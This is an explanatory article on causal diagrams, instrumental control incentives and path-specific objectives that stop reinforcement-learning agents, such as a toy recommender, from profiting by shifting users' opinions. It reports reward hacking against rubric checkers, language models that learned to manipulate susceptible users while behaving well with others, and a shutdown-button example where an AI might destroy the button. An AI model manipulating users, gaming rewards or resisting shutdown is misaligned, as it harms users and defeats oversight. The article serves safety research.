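# Causal diagrams as constraints on what a reinforcement-learning agent is rewarded for

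## How does a causal diagram show what an agent is rewarded for bringing about?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and shifts over time towards behaviour that brings larger rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action given what it has observed. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

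This objective doesn't depend on how the return came about. A recommender system rewarded for clicks earns the same reward for a click whether it found the reader something they wanted to read or made the reader more likely to click. Over the past several years, a group of researchers, many of them at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, has worked on a different design. The designer draws a causal diagram of the environment, with an arrow wherever one thing may directly affect another, and marks the paths along which the agent's influence may earn reward. The objective leaves out influence along the other paths, so it is called a path-specific objective. This design requires an exact definition of when an agent earns its reward by way of its influence on a particular thing. The definition builds on the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and a very small example can show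 most of it.

### A recommender with two posts

Take an invented recommender with a single choice to make. It can show a user a calm post or a stirring post, and its reward is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The stirring post changes the user's opinion on the subject, while the calm post leaves it as it was. The chance of a click depends on the post and on the opinion:

| | Opinion unchanged | Opinion changed |
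| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm post | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Stirring post | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Only two of the four cells occur. The calm post occurs with an unchanged opinion and has an average reward of 0.5, while the stirring post occurs with a changed opinion and has an average reward of 0.7. A recommender that maximises expected reward therefore shows the stirring post. Within each column, however, the stirring post's reward is 0.1 lower than the calm post's. Its average reward is higher overall only because users whose opinion has changed click more on everything.

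That last sentence relies on the two cells that never occur, such as the one where a user reads the stirring post and keeps their old opinion. Structural causal models give statements about such cases a definite meaning.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a fixed function from its direct causes and independent random noise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, follow Pearl in writing it as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P \rangle$:

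- $V$ is the set of endogenous variables, the ones the model is about.
- $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of exogenous variables, one source of noise $\mathcal{E}^X$ for each variable $X$ in $V$. They stand for whatever the model leaves out.
- $F$ contains one function $f^X$ per variable, which takes the values of $X$'s direct causes (its parents, $\mathrm{Pa}^X$) and its noise, and returns the value of $X$. No variable may be a cause of itself, even by a roundabout route.
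- $P$ is a probability distribution over the noise, with the separate sources independent of one another.

The noise is the only source of randomness in the model. Given a noise value $\varepsilon$, the functions determine everything else. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that any environment for a reinforcement-learning agent has an underlying model of this form, and that the field's standard settings implicitly assume one.

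The recommender example has three variables: the post $D$, the opinion $O$ and the click $U$. The function for $O$ returns "changed" if the post is stirring and "unchanged" if it is calm, and does not depend on its noise. The noise for $U$ is the roll of a fair ten-sided die. When the post is calm and the opinion is unchanged, the user clicks if the roll is 5 or less. The thresholds for the other three combinations of post and opinion are 8, 4 and 7, as in the table.

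An intervention, $do(X = x)$, sets the variable $X$ to the value $x$ by replacing its function $f^X$ with the constant $x$. This cuts $X$ off from its usual causes and leaves every other function unchanged. The notation $W_x$ stands for the value that another variable $W$ takes in the altered model. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, uses a lawn and a sprinkler to show how intervening differs from observing. The sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy nine times in ten when it is on and one time in ten when it is off. Seeing healthy grass therefore raises the probability that the sprinkler is on from 0.5 to 0.9, but laying healthy turf, $do(H = 1)$, leaves it at 0.5, because the turf would be healthy whether or not the sprinkler was on.

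Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish seeing and doing from a third activity, imagining, which means working out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, given what did happen. Whether braking hard will avoid an accident is a question about doing, but whether hard braking prevented an accident is a question about imagining, because it depends on what would have happened without it. To answer the second question, one keeps the noise in a structural causal model the same and changes a function. Suppose the recommender showed the stirring post, the die came up 6, and the user clicked. If the recommender had shown a calm post and the roll had been the same, the user would not have clicked, because a click would then have required a 5 or less. If the die had come up 3, the user would have clicked on either post.

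### Sending an effect down one channel

The nested counterfactual takes this one step further. It is the value an outcome would take if one variable were as it would have been under another action, with the rest unchanged. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues would write it as $U_{O_d}$, where

$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) := U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{with } o = O_d(\varepsilon).$$

The calculation runs the model twice. The first run uses the alternative post $d$ and records the resulting opinion. The second run uses the same noise and the post the recommender actually chose, but holds the opinion at its value from the first run. The alternative post therefore affects the click only through the opinion.

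Suppose the actual post is stirring and the alternative is calm. The first pass gives an unchanged opinion. The second combines the stirring post with that opinion, and the user clicks on a roll of 4 or less, so the expected value in the lower left cell of the table is 0.4. The upper right cell covers the opposite case, where a calm post is shown to a user who has the opinion the stirring post would have produced, and the expected value is 0.8.

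*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a more everyday example. A lecturer is considering whether to put a lecture online. Doing so might change test results directly, because students can replay the lecture, and indirectly, because fewer of them attend. The nested counterfactual here is what the test results would be if the lecture were not online but attendance were as low as it would be with the lecture online.

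### Adding an agent to the graph

A structural causal model has a graph with one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that represents an agent. Some nodes are the agent's decisions, others are the utilities it maximises, and the rest are parts of the environment. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before it chooses, and no arrows leave a utility.

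The recommender's diagram has a decision $D$ (the post), an ordinary node $O$ (the opinion) and a utility $U$ (the click). Its arrows form two directed paths from decision to utility, $D \to U$ and $D \to O \to U$. No arrow enters $D$ because this recommender observes nothing about the user before choosing a post.

Every node except the decision node has a function, and the agent supplies the missing one by adopting a policy $\pi$. The model then becomes an ordinary structural causal model, so the usual methods for analysing interventions and counterfactuals apply. An optimal policy, $\pi^*$, maximises the expected sum of the utilities. The published analysis covers only diagrams with a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues note that this decision can be the choice of a policy for a Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent acting over many steps.

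Decision analysts originally developed influence diagrams to help people choose well, and for that purpose the arrows need not all be causal. Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to predict an agent's incentives, so they require every arrow to reflect the real causal structure. In the recommender's case, for example, the post fully determines the opinion, so someone could delete the arrow from opinion to click, set click rates at 0.5 for calm posts and 0.7 for stirring ones, and match the statistics of every possible policy exactly. The diagram would still be wrong about why stirring posts get more clicks. Everitt and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure in an appendix.

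### The instrumental control incentive

The central definition is now short. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$, given what the agent has observed ($\mathrm{pa}^D$), if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,].$$

The right-hand side is what the agent expects to earn. The left-hand side is what it would expect to earn if $X$ alone took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. If the two differ, an optimal agent gains or loses utility through its influence on $X$. The 2021 paper does not say how to choose $d$, but the 2020 preprint says the two sides need to differ for only one $d$. The condition could hardly require a difference for every $d$, because the two sides are equal when $d$ is the decision the agent actually takes.

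The recommender's only optimal policy is to show the stirring post, which is worth 0.7. If it still showed that post but the user's opinion were what the calm post would have produced, the value would fall to 0.4. Because the value changes, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

The size of the gap is also meaningful, because the incentive corresponds to what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of an action's effect that passes through a given variable. The stirring post scores 0.2 higher than the calm one overall. Its direct effect, with the user's opinion unchanged, is a loss of 0.1. The change in opinion adds 0.3, which is more than the post's entire advantage.

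In a series of explanatory posts, Everitt, Fox and colleagues picture the test by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects the agent's utility. With the second copy fixed on "stirring", switching the first from "stirring" to "calm" lowers the recommender's utility by 0.3.

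An instrumental control incentive means that influencing a variable would change the agent's reward, but whether the agent actually alters the variable depends on the rest of the numbers. Suppose the lower right cell of the table held 0.45 instead of 0.7. The best action would then be the calm post, at 0.5, and the optimal recommender would leave the user's opinion alone. The incentive would remain, because keeping the calm post but substituting the opinion that the stirring post would have produced raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8. The recommender would benefit from changing the opinion if it could do so without showing the stirring post, but it can't. In other cases the influence could lower the reward, since the definition requires only that the two values be unequal.

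The definition also excludes influence that does not affect the agent's reward. If the stirring post put the user in a bad temper with their family, and the temper did not affect clicks, the agent would have no instrumental control incentive on the temper, even if every optimal policy reliably produced it. Carey's thesis introduces a separate concept, the impact incentive, to cover such side effects.

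### What the earlier definitions got wrong

The definition of this incentive took a few years to reach this form. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) started from what decision analysts call the value of control. It defined an agent as having an "intervention incentive" on a variable if the agent could do better with the power to set that variable to any value. The recommender has an intervention incentive on the user's opinion because it would earn 0.8 instead of 0.7 if it could set the opinion to "changed" and still show the calm post.

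This definition also counts things that an agent would like to control but can't affect. The 2019 preprint already acknowledged this for variables that the decision does not affect, noting that people may wish for weaker gravity but can't do much about it. The following year, Carey and colleagues treated it as a shortcoming of the definition. Under it, a chess program always has an incentive to bring about its opponent's immediate resignation, even when no move could do so, and the definition therefore overstates the incentives that shape what the program does. They proposed a "control incentive" instead, which replaces the utility under arbitrary control of $X$ with the nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$. This restricts the test to values of $X$ that some decision by the agent would produce.

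The 2021 AAAI paper merged the two preprints. It kept the value of control as a separate concept and renamed the newer one "instrumental control incentive", because the agent controls $X$ as a means of getting utility. Chapter 3 of Carey's thesis, the fullest later treatment, extends the definition from single variables to sets of variables, which matters when the agent's influence runs through several parts of the environment at once.

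### Reading the incentive off the graph

Computing the incentive for the recommender took a complete table of click probabilities. Designers rarely have one. What they may have is a reasonable idea of what affects what, and for them the most useful result in this literature is a criterion that needs only the graph. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through $X$:

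$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one choice of functions and noise compatible with its arrows produces that incentive. The theorem shows that the criterion is sound, meaning that if a graph has no such path, no model with that graph has the incentive. It also shows that the criterion is complete, meaning that it rules out the incentive whenever the graph alone could justify doing so.

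Soundness is the easier half to prove. If no directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to $U$, then either $D$ cannot reach $X$ or $X$ cannot reach $U$. In the first case, $X$ takes the same value under every decision, so $X_d = X$ and replacing $X$ with $X_d$ changes nothing. In the second case, the replacement may change $X$, but $X$ cannot affect the utility. Either way, $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ for every value of the noise, so the two expectations in the definition are equal under every policy.

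To prove completeness, assume there is a path from the decision through $X$ to the utility $U$, and build a model in which the incentive appears. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later node on the path, including $U$, copy the node before it, and set everything off the path to 0. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. Under the alternative $d = 0$, $X$ would have been 0. Holding $X$ at 0 makes the rest of the path copy 0 into the utility, so the agent earns 0 instead of 1 and the incentive exists. Carey's version for sets of variables uses the same construction and follows the last member of the set along the path.

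Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a richer recommender, whose diagram also contains the user's original opinions and a model of those opinions that the system consults. Both have a positive value of control, since controlling either could in principle help to raise clicks. Neither is downstream of the posts, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them. It does have one on the clicks, which are its objective, and on the user's opinions after the posts have influenced them. As an example of the incentive on opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest that a recommender might raise its click rate by making users emotional, because emotional users may be easier to predict.

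### Possible incentives and actual ones

The criterion supports a much stronger conclusion when a path is missing than when one is present. According to a note on reading causal diagrams in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), an arrow encodes the possibility of a mechanism, "but not its necessity", and a diagram's assumptions lie in its missing arrows. A missing path is therefore a substantive claim that implies there is no incentive, while a path shows only that some model with those arrows would have the incentive.

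A path in the diagram does not guarantee an incentive. Suppose the calm post earns 0.5 and the stirring post 0.7 whatever the user's opinion. The graph can keep its arrow from opinion to click, and the recommender still shows the stirring post and earns 0.7. But substituting the unchanged opinion no longer affects what it earns, so the incentive on the opinion disappears. Neither the diagram nor the recommender's behaviour distinguishes this case from the original.

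The graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a gap of 0.3 looks the same as a gap of 0.0003. Everitt and colleagues list this among the limits of their results, along with the need to know the causal relationships beforehand. The limit is tolerable for a designer who wants to remove an incentive, because they need to know only that the incentive is absent, and that conclusion holds whatever the unknown numbers turn out to be.

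A more awkward limit is that the verdict can depend on what one regards as the agent. Carey gives the example of a system that uses Q-learning, in which the learner estimates the return it can expect from each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole learner is the agent and the real reward is its utility, the next state of the environment lies on the path from action to utility, so the criterion is met. If only the inner routine that picks the action is the agent, its utility is the estimate, and the next state no longer lies between the action and the utility, so the incentive disappears. The system is the same in both descriptions, and any harm it does to the next state may be just as finely tuned to its reward.

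Everitt, Fox and colleagues report the same difficulty for systems in which one component chooses actions and another scores them. They note that the single-decision criterion should be used only when no other mechanism in the system would adapt to the hypothetical change. Q-learning fails this condition when the agent is defined as only the inner routine that chooses actions. If the next state stopped affecting the reward, further training would change the estimates, and the routine would start choosing differently. For a trained system, it is therefore safer to use a diagram that treats the whole learner as the agent and the reward it was trained on as the utility.

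## Why restrict which effects count instead of writing a better reward?

When a reward produces behaviour nobody wanted, the usual response is to write a better one. For the recommender, that might mean rewarding something other than clicks, or penalising it for changing users' opinions. Whether this works depends on what a reward function can express and whether anyone can write down what they want to happen to the user's opinion.

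### What a reward function can express

A reward function takes the state of the environment and the agent's action, and sometimes the next state, and returns a number. That number doesn't depend on how a state came about unless the state contains a record of it.

Suppose the recommender shows the stirring post to two users. Both change their opinion and click, but the die comes up 3 for the first user and 6 for the second. A user whose opinion hasn't changed clicks on the stirring post if the roll is 4 or less, so the first user would have clicked anyway, while the second clicked only because their opinion changed. A designer might want to reward only the first click. But the post, the opinion and the click are the same in both cases, so any reward computed from those three things alone is also the same.

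A designer who knew the whole table of click rates could avoid this problem by rewarding the recommender with averages from the table, 0.5 for showing the calm post and 0.4 for showing the stirring one. This is an ordinary reward function, and it leads the recommender to show the calm post. But nobody can observe the 0.4, because it belongs to one of the two cells that never occur. A path-specific objective is a method for calculating such numbers from a causal model.

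Reward functions have other known limits. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a simple example, "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then left and right are both optimal moves in every state, so zigzagging is optimal too. Adding the agent's first move to the state would solve that problem. But adding more history to the state wouldn't distinguish the two clicks, because they differ only in what each user would have done with their old opinion.

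### Leaving the opinion out of the formula

The recommender gains by changing the user's opinions even though its reward never included opinions, so leaving them out of the reward does not remove the incentive to change them.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) splits the state of the environment into a part $S$, for which a designer can write a sensible reward, and a part $Z$, for which that is hard. Even if the reward depends only on $S$, an action can affect it by changing $Z$, which then changes $S$ a step later. The link from $Z$ to $S$ is part of the environment, so editing the reward formula can't remove it.

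*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) simulates a media recommender with this structure. Its state consists of six running counts, which record how many items of each political leaning the system has recommended and how many of each the user has clicked. The state does not include the user's polarisation, yet showing a left-wing item to a right-wing user multiplies a hidden variable of that user by a random "polarization factor" that averages more than one.

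### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable if deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. They call a part delicate if it is both, and give a person's political beliefs as an example. By contrast, a company may know exactly what price to put on the bandwidth its recommendations use, so it can include bandwidth in the reward.

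For delicate state, they propose removing the agent's incentive to control it. This makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to cause harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, in computer security, requiring someone to type "Delete my_repo" prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop an attacker, whereas requiring a secret password does both. Their design is meant for systems that already withstand accidents but not attacks. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that political beliefs may be like this, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. They regard proving stability as an open problem.

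### Five reasons why a state is hard to reward

A better reward may have to rank outcomes that have no agreed ranking. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of users' beliefs, preferences and political views, where a ranking may not exist or may be unethical to build into a system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the difficulty precise with the example of Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently never wants to see them, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would always want to, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences. Most readers will side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers can describe a different situation in which the influence seems welcome, so the mathematics alone can't settle whose preferences should count.

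An ordering can also exist but be too vague to write down. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Gentle scratching is clearly better, but the reward didn't capture that preference well enough.

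Even a clear and correct reward may be unenforceable. If the delicate state is the physical machinery that computes the reward, an agent that alters the machinery may also remove the penalty for altering it.

Sometimes the reason is legal. A reward for moving an asset's market price would be easy to write, but deliberately influencing that price may be market manipulation.

The last reason is that designers may want to keep roles separate. One agent may rely on another's performance measure, which stops being useful if the agent being measured tries to shift it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to how a society may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

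Of these five problems, only vagueness would shrink if people became better at writing rewards.

### How designers write rewards now

In much recent robotics work, a language model writes the reward as a short program, a learning algorithm trains policies on it, and the language model revises the program based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 variations on this loop and found that only four clearly helped. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's reward, but all nine looked unnatural to the only two raters, both of whom wrote the paper. A further check didn't depend on the raters' judgement. Hand-written scripts earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the fault is in the reward, not the training.

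Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start from a plain description of the task. The designer asks why each goal matters until only fundamental objectives remain, finds a measurable stand-in for each, and sets the weights by asking people to compare outcomes. The causal graph here serves to identify redundant measurements, since measuring a cause can replace measuring its effects. Every route by which the agent influences a chosen variable still counts toward the reward. The method also assumes that each objective has a measurable stand-in, and where none exists, Shi and Knox advise breaking the objective up or redefining it. This works for a car journey, where duration, cost and jolts can be measured, but it doesn't help with a user's politics, where the objective itself is in dispute.

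For language models, the reward often comes from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that another model checks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong checker. Among the criteria that the checker newly credited the model with satisfying, they measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak checker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. A better checker still can't make up for failings that the rubric leaves out. Even with the strong checker, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

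### Four designs for one recommender

The recommender's designer has at least three alternatives to a path-specific objective, and each asks for different information.

| Design | What the recommender maximises | What the designer must supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned reward | A score predicted from people's feedback | Feedback, and a choice of whose judgement counts: the user's before the post or after it |
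| Penalty | Clicks, minus a fine for each changed opinion | A way to detect changed opinions, and the size of the fine |
| Constrained decision process | Clicks, with a cap on the rate of changed opinions | A way to detect changed opinions, and the cap |
| Path-specific objective | Clicks as they would be if opinions had developed as under the calm post | A causal diagram, a default post, and click rates for a combination that never occurs |

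Learning the reward from feedback saves the designer from writing it, but doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence people's opinions. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that people have to see a system's behaviour before they can judge it, so the behaviour can change the preferences they judge it by. This leaves a directed path from decision through opinion to reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows that learning a reward during training adds a path, since the agent's actions affect the feedback that determines later rewards. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports the effect in language models trained on simulated user feedback. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate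 them while behaving properly with everyone else.

There is no fully satisfactory way to choose whose judgement sets the reward. If Bob's preferences at each moment set it, the recommender receives −100 for his first exposure to conspiracy theories and +100 for each later one, so over any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him. Using only his initial preferences removes that incentive, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a therapy chatbot built this way might go on encouraging whatever unhealthy thoughts a patient started with. Farquhar and colleagues count a frozen model of the user's preferences as one form of their own design, so the warning applies to that form too. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of making the choice, and each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best policy was to do nothing.

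Another weakness of feedback is that people often choose things as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this can do in an environment with three states. The agent must pass through an intermediate state with a small negative reward to reach a high-reward state, and must then wait a long time before it can try again. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state even a small part of the high-reward state's value, the agent may stay in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible result under the true reward.

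A penalty is easier to analyse. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each changed opinion, the stirring post is worth $0.7 - \lambda$ and the calm post 0.5, so any penalty above 0.2 makes the recommender choose the calm post. A penalty of 0.3 gives the stirring post a score of 0.4, the same as under the path-specific objective, because the change of opinion adds exactly 0.3 to the post's value. But the penalty has to grow with the gain from changing opinions. If users with changed opinions clicked on stirring posts 95% of the time, the stirring post would be worth 0.65 after the penalty and the recommender would choose it again. Its path-specific score would still be 0.4. The penalty also applies only to changes that somebody detects. The essay *Reward Function Design* argues that, during training, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying.

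In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) showed what a penalty needs when nobody can name the bad outcome. They assumed a rule for how users choose items given their preferences, learned from past data how those preferences change, and listed some changes they considered safe, such as those that random recommendations would produce. The penalty grew as the changes caused by the recommender moved further from the safe ones. With the penalty, simulated users' engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, but engagement as judged by their original preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Some rise was expected because the training objective included this second measure. Such a penalty needs much of the same causal knowledge as a path-specific objective, and someone must also choose its weights.

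A constrained decision process replaces the fine with a limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines it as maximising the expected reward while keeping each expected cost $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ at or below a limit $d_i$, and *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback* (2020) uses this form for a recommender. If the designer lets at most 10% of users change their opinion, the best policy shows the stirring post to a random 10% and earns 0.52. No fixed fine singles out that policy, since the recommender shows everyone the stirring post if the fine is below 0.2 and the calm one if it is above 0.2. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits partly on these grounds. A limit is set in the units of the required outcome, so anyone can check whether a system meets it. A coefficient sets only the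 trade-off between reward and cost, and finding the right one usually takes several full training runs.

Changing opinions still increases reward under a cap, however, so the recommender uses its whole allowance. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that limits above zero confuse the statement of the problem with a tuning parameter, and sets the limit at zero. In the example, the recommender chooses the calm post under either a zero limit or the path-specific objective. The choices would differ if the stirring post were more appealing in itself, with a click rate of 0.6 among users whose opinion stayed the same, against 0.5 for the calm post. The zero limit would still forbid the stirring post, but under the path-specific objective the recommender would choose it, and opinions would change as a side effect. Ward and colleagues describe this as the difference between trying not to influence people and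 not trying to influence them.

### When a penalty is enough

If a designer can name the bad outcome and detect it reliably, a penalty or a limit is simpler, and neither requires click rates for hypothetical users. In Farquhar and colleagues' demonstration, an agent can shove a person off a path to get past, and they concede that a large enough penalty for shoving would also work there. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences and object to them only for requirements that are not negotiable.

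A path-specific objective also gives up return by design. The recommender earns 0.5 when it could earn 0.7, and it would lose the same amount if the stirring post had corrected a false belief. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a low return is no mistake when the reward leaves out things the designer cares about. That is a good answer for state that really is delicate, but where the designer could have written an adequate reward, losing return has no benefit. Someone also has to decide which state to treat as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their own recommender experiment, they put users' preferences off limits but let the system earn reward by building users' loyalty.

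## How is one channel of influence removed from the objective?

A path-specific objective needs a rule for cutting one influence out of a causal model and a value to put in its place. The rule comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), which is about measuring causes. Jessica Taylor later proposed a similar objective for AI systems. Farquhar and colleagues drew on both and extended the idea from a single choice to a long series.

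### Switching off a path

In some disputes only one route of influence matters. Pearl cites a US ruling on hiring discrimination in which the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Race may also affect hiring through qualifications, but the court's question excluded that route.

Pearl's main example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. To find out, it needs the drug's effect when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. A trial in which nobody takes aspirin wouldn't measure this, because people also get headaches for other reasons and would go on treating them. Pearl calls this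 effect the natural direct effect, and contrasts it with the controlled direct effect, where everyone takes a prescribed dose. If a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug helps them only in combination with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero but the controlled direct effect at a dose of one tablet is not.

With a single intermediate variable, it's enough to hold that variable at its default value. This fails when the permitted route runs through variables that also feed an excluded route, since those variables have to change. Pearl therefore works on arrows instead of variables:

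1. Choose the set of arrows $g$ along which the effect may travel.
2. Choose a default action $x^*$. With the noise $u$ held fixed, compute the value that every variable takes under it.
3. Split each variable's direct causes into those whose arrow is in $g$, written $pa_i(g)$, and the rest, $pa_i(\bar g)$. Feed the variable the default values of the rest:
$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\, pa_i^*(\bar g),\, u\big).$$
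4. In this altered model, compute the outcome under the action $x$ and subtract the outcome under $x^*$.

The result is the path-specific effect of $x$. Pearl illustrates this with a model where $X$ affects $Z$, both affect $W$, and $Z$ and $W$ affect $Y$. Suppose only the route $X \to Z \to W \to Y$ should count. Then $W$ receives the real value of $Z$ but the default value of $X$, while $Y$ receives the real value of $W$ but the default value of $Z$. $Z$ therefore has two values, one for each arrow leaving it. If $z = x$, $w = z + x$ and $y = z + 2w$, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises $y$ by 5 in total, and by 2 along the chosen route.

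For the recommender, the permitted arrow runs from post to click, and the default action is the calm post. The stirring post now scores 0.4 and the calm post 0.5, so the recommender switches to the calm post.

### Choosing actions by a path-specific effect

If we can measure an action's effect along one causal route, we can also pick the action with the best effect along that route, and people outside AI safety have done this too. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) describes earlier work on HIV therapy that looked for the treatment rule with the greatest effect on patients' immune cell counts. That work fixed each patient's adherence, meaning how reliably they take their pills, at what it would have been under a reference treatment, so that a drug got no credit for being easier to keep taking.

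Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, compared ten ads from a log of about 3.2 million ad displays to find which was best at drawing clicks apart from its position on the page. The ad with the highest click rate had appeared in the top slot 23.7% of the time. When they scored every ad as if it had appeared in the same slots as a common reference ad, the best was a different ad that had appeared at the top only 9.9% of the time.

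The proposal for AI systems came in a short post by Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which credits the idea to Chris Olah. Let $A$ be the system's action, $B$ the channel to ignore, and $C$ the outcome, with utility $U(C)$. In the motivating example, $C$ is the reward signal and $B$ is the source code of the program that produces it. The system should collect reward but gain nothing by rewriting the code. For two probability distributions over actions, $d$ and $d'$, Taylor defines

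$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\big[U(C)\big], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

The formula draws two actions separately. The first, $A$, affects only the channel, and the second, $A'$, has every other effect. A distribution $d$ is optimal if, when $d$ sets the channel, no other distribution $d'$ scores higher than $d$.

Here the default is the agent's own behaviour, so the definition is circular and its solution is a fixed point. This causes no trouble for the recommender, because showing the calm post is the only fixed point. If it usually shows the calm post, opinions stay as they were and the calm post scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4. If it usually shows the stirring post, opinions change, but the calm post still scores higher, 0.8 to 0.7.

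Taylor's own example works less well. An AI can make paperclips, and a button can shut it down. Its utility is the number of paperclips if the button is not pressed, and it is rewarded for shutting down if the button is pressed.

| Action | Button | Utility with the button up | Utility with the button down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down at once | Stays up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Goes down | 0 | 5 |
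| Make 10 paperclips | Goes down | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Stays up | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the AI shuts down at once, the button stays up, and with the button up it would have done better to make ten paperclips. If it makes ten paperclips, somebody presses the button, and with the button down it would have done better to shut down. The only solution is to choose between these two actions at random, with even odds. Each then scores 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it. So the AI leaves the button alone, as intended. But its real utility is zero in every run, because somebody presses the button whenever it makes paperclips and nobody does when it shuts down.

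Finding the fixed point also gets harder as the game gets longer. For a ten-step version, Taylor described a policy worth 5 as optimal, but a commenter then found a policy worth 6 as a response to it. A follow-up post, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests making the channel artificially independent of the action. This removes the circularity only if someone supplies a distribution over actions from outside, because the channel's probabilities depend on what the agent tends to do.

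### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues apply Pearl's construction to an agent that acts many times, and they let the designer supply the default. They divide the state at each step $t$ into two parts, which they call robust ($S_t$) and delicate ($Z_t$). Each part can affect the reward and can depend on the previous action and on either part of the previous state.

For a decision $A_t$, the designer picks the arrows to keep, $G'$, and a default action $\bar a$. For the agent's later decisions, the method uses a policy $\pi$, the one the agent currently expects to follow. The path-specific objective for an action $a$ is then its effect on the total return $\mathcal{U}$ along the arrows in $G'$:

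$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon).$$

To protect the delicate state, the designer removes the arrows from $A_k$ to $Z_{k+1}$ and from $S_k$ to $Z_{k+1}$ for the present step and all later ones. Removing only the first set would still let an action change the delicate state indirectly, by changing the robust state. The designer keeps the arrows out of the delicate state, such as the one from opinion to click.

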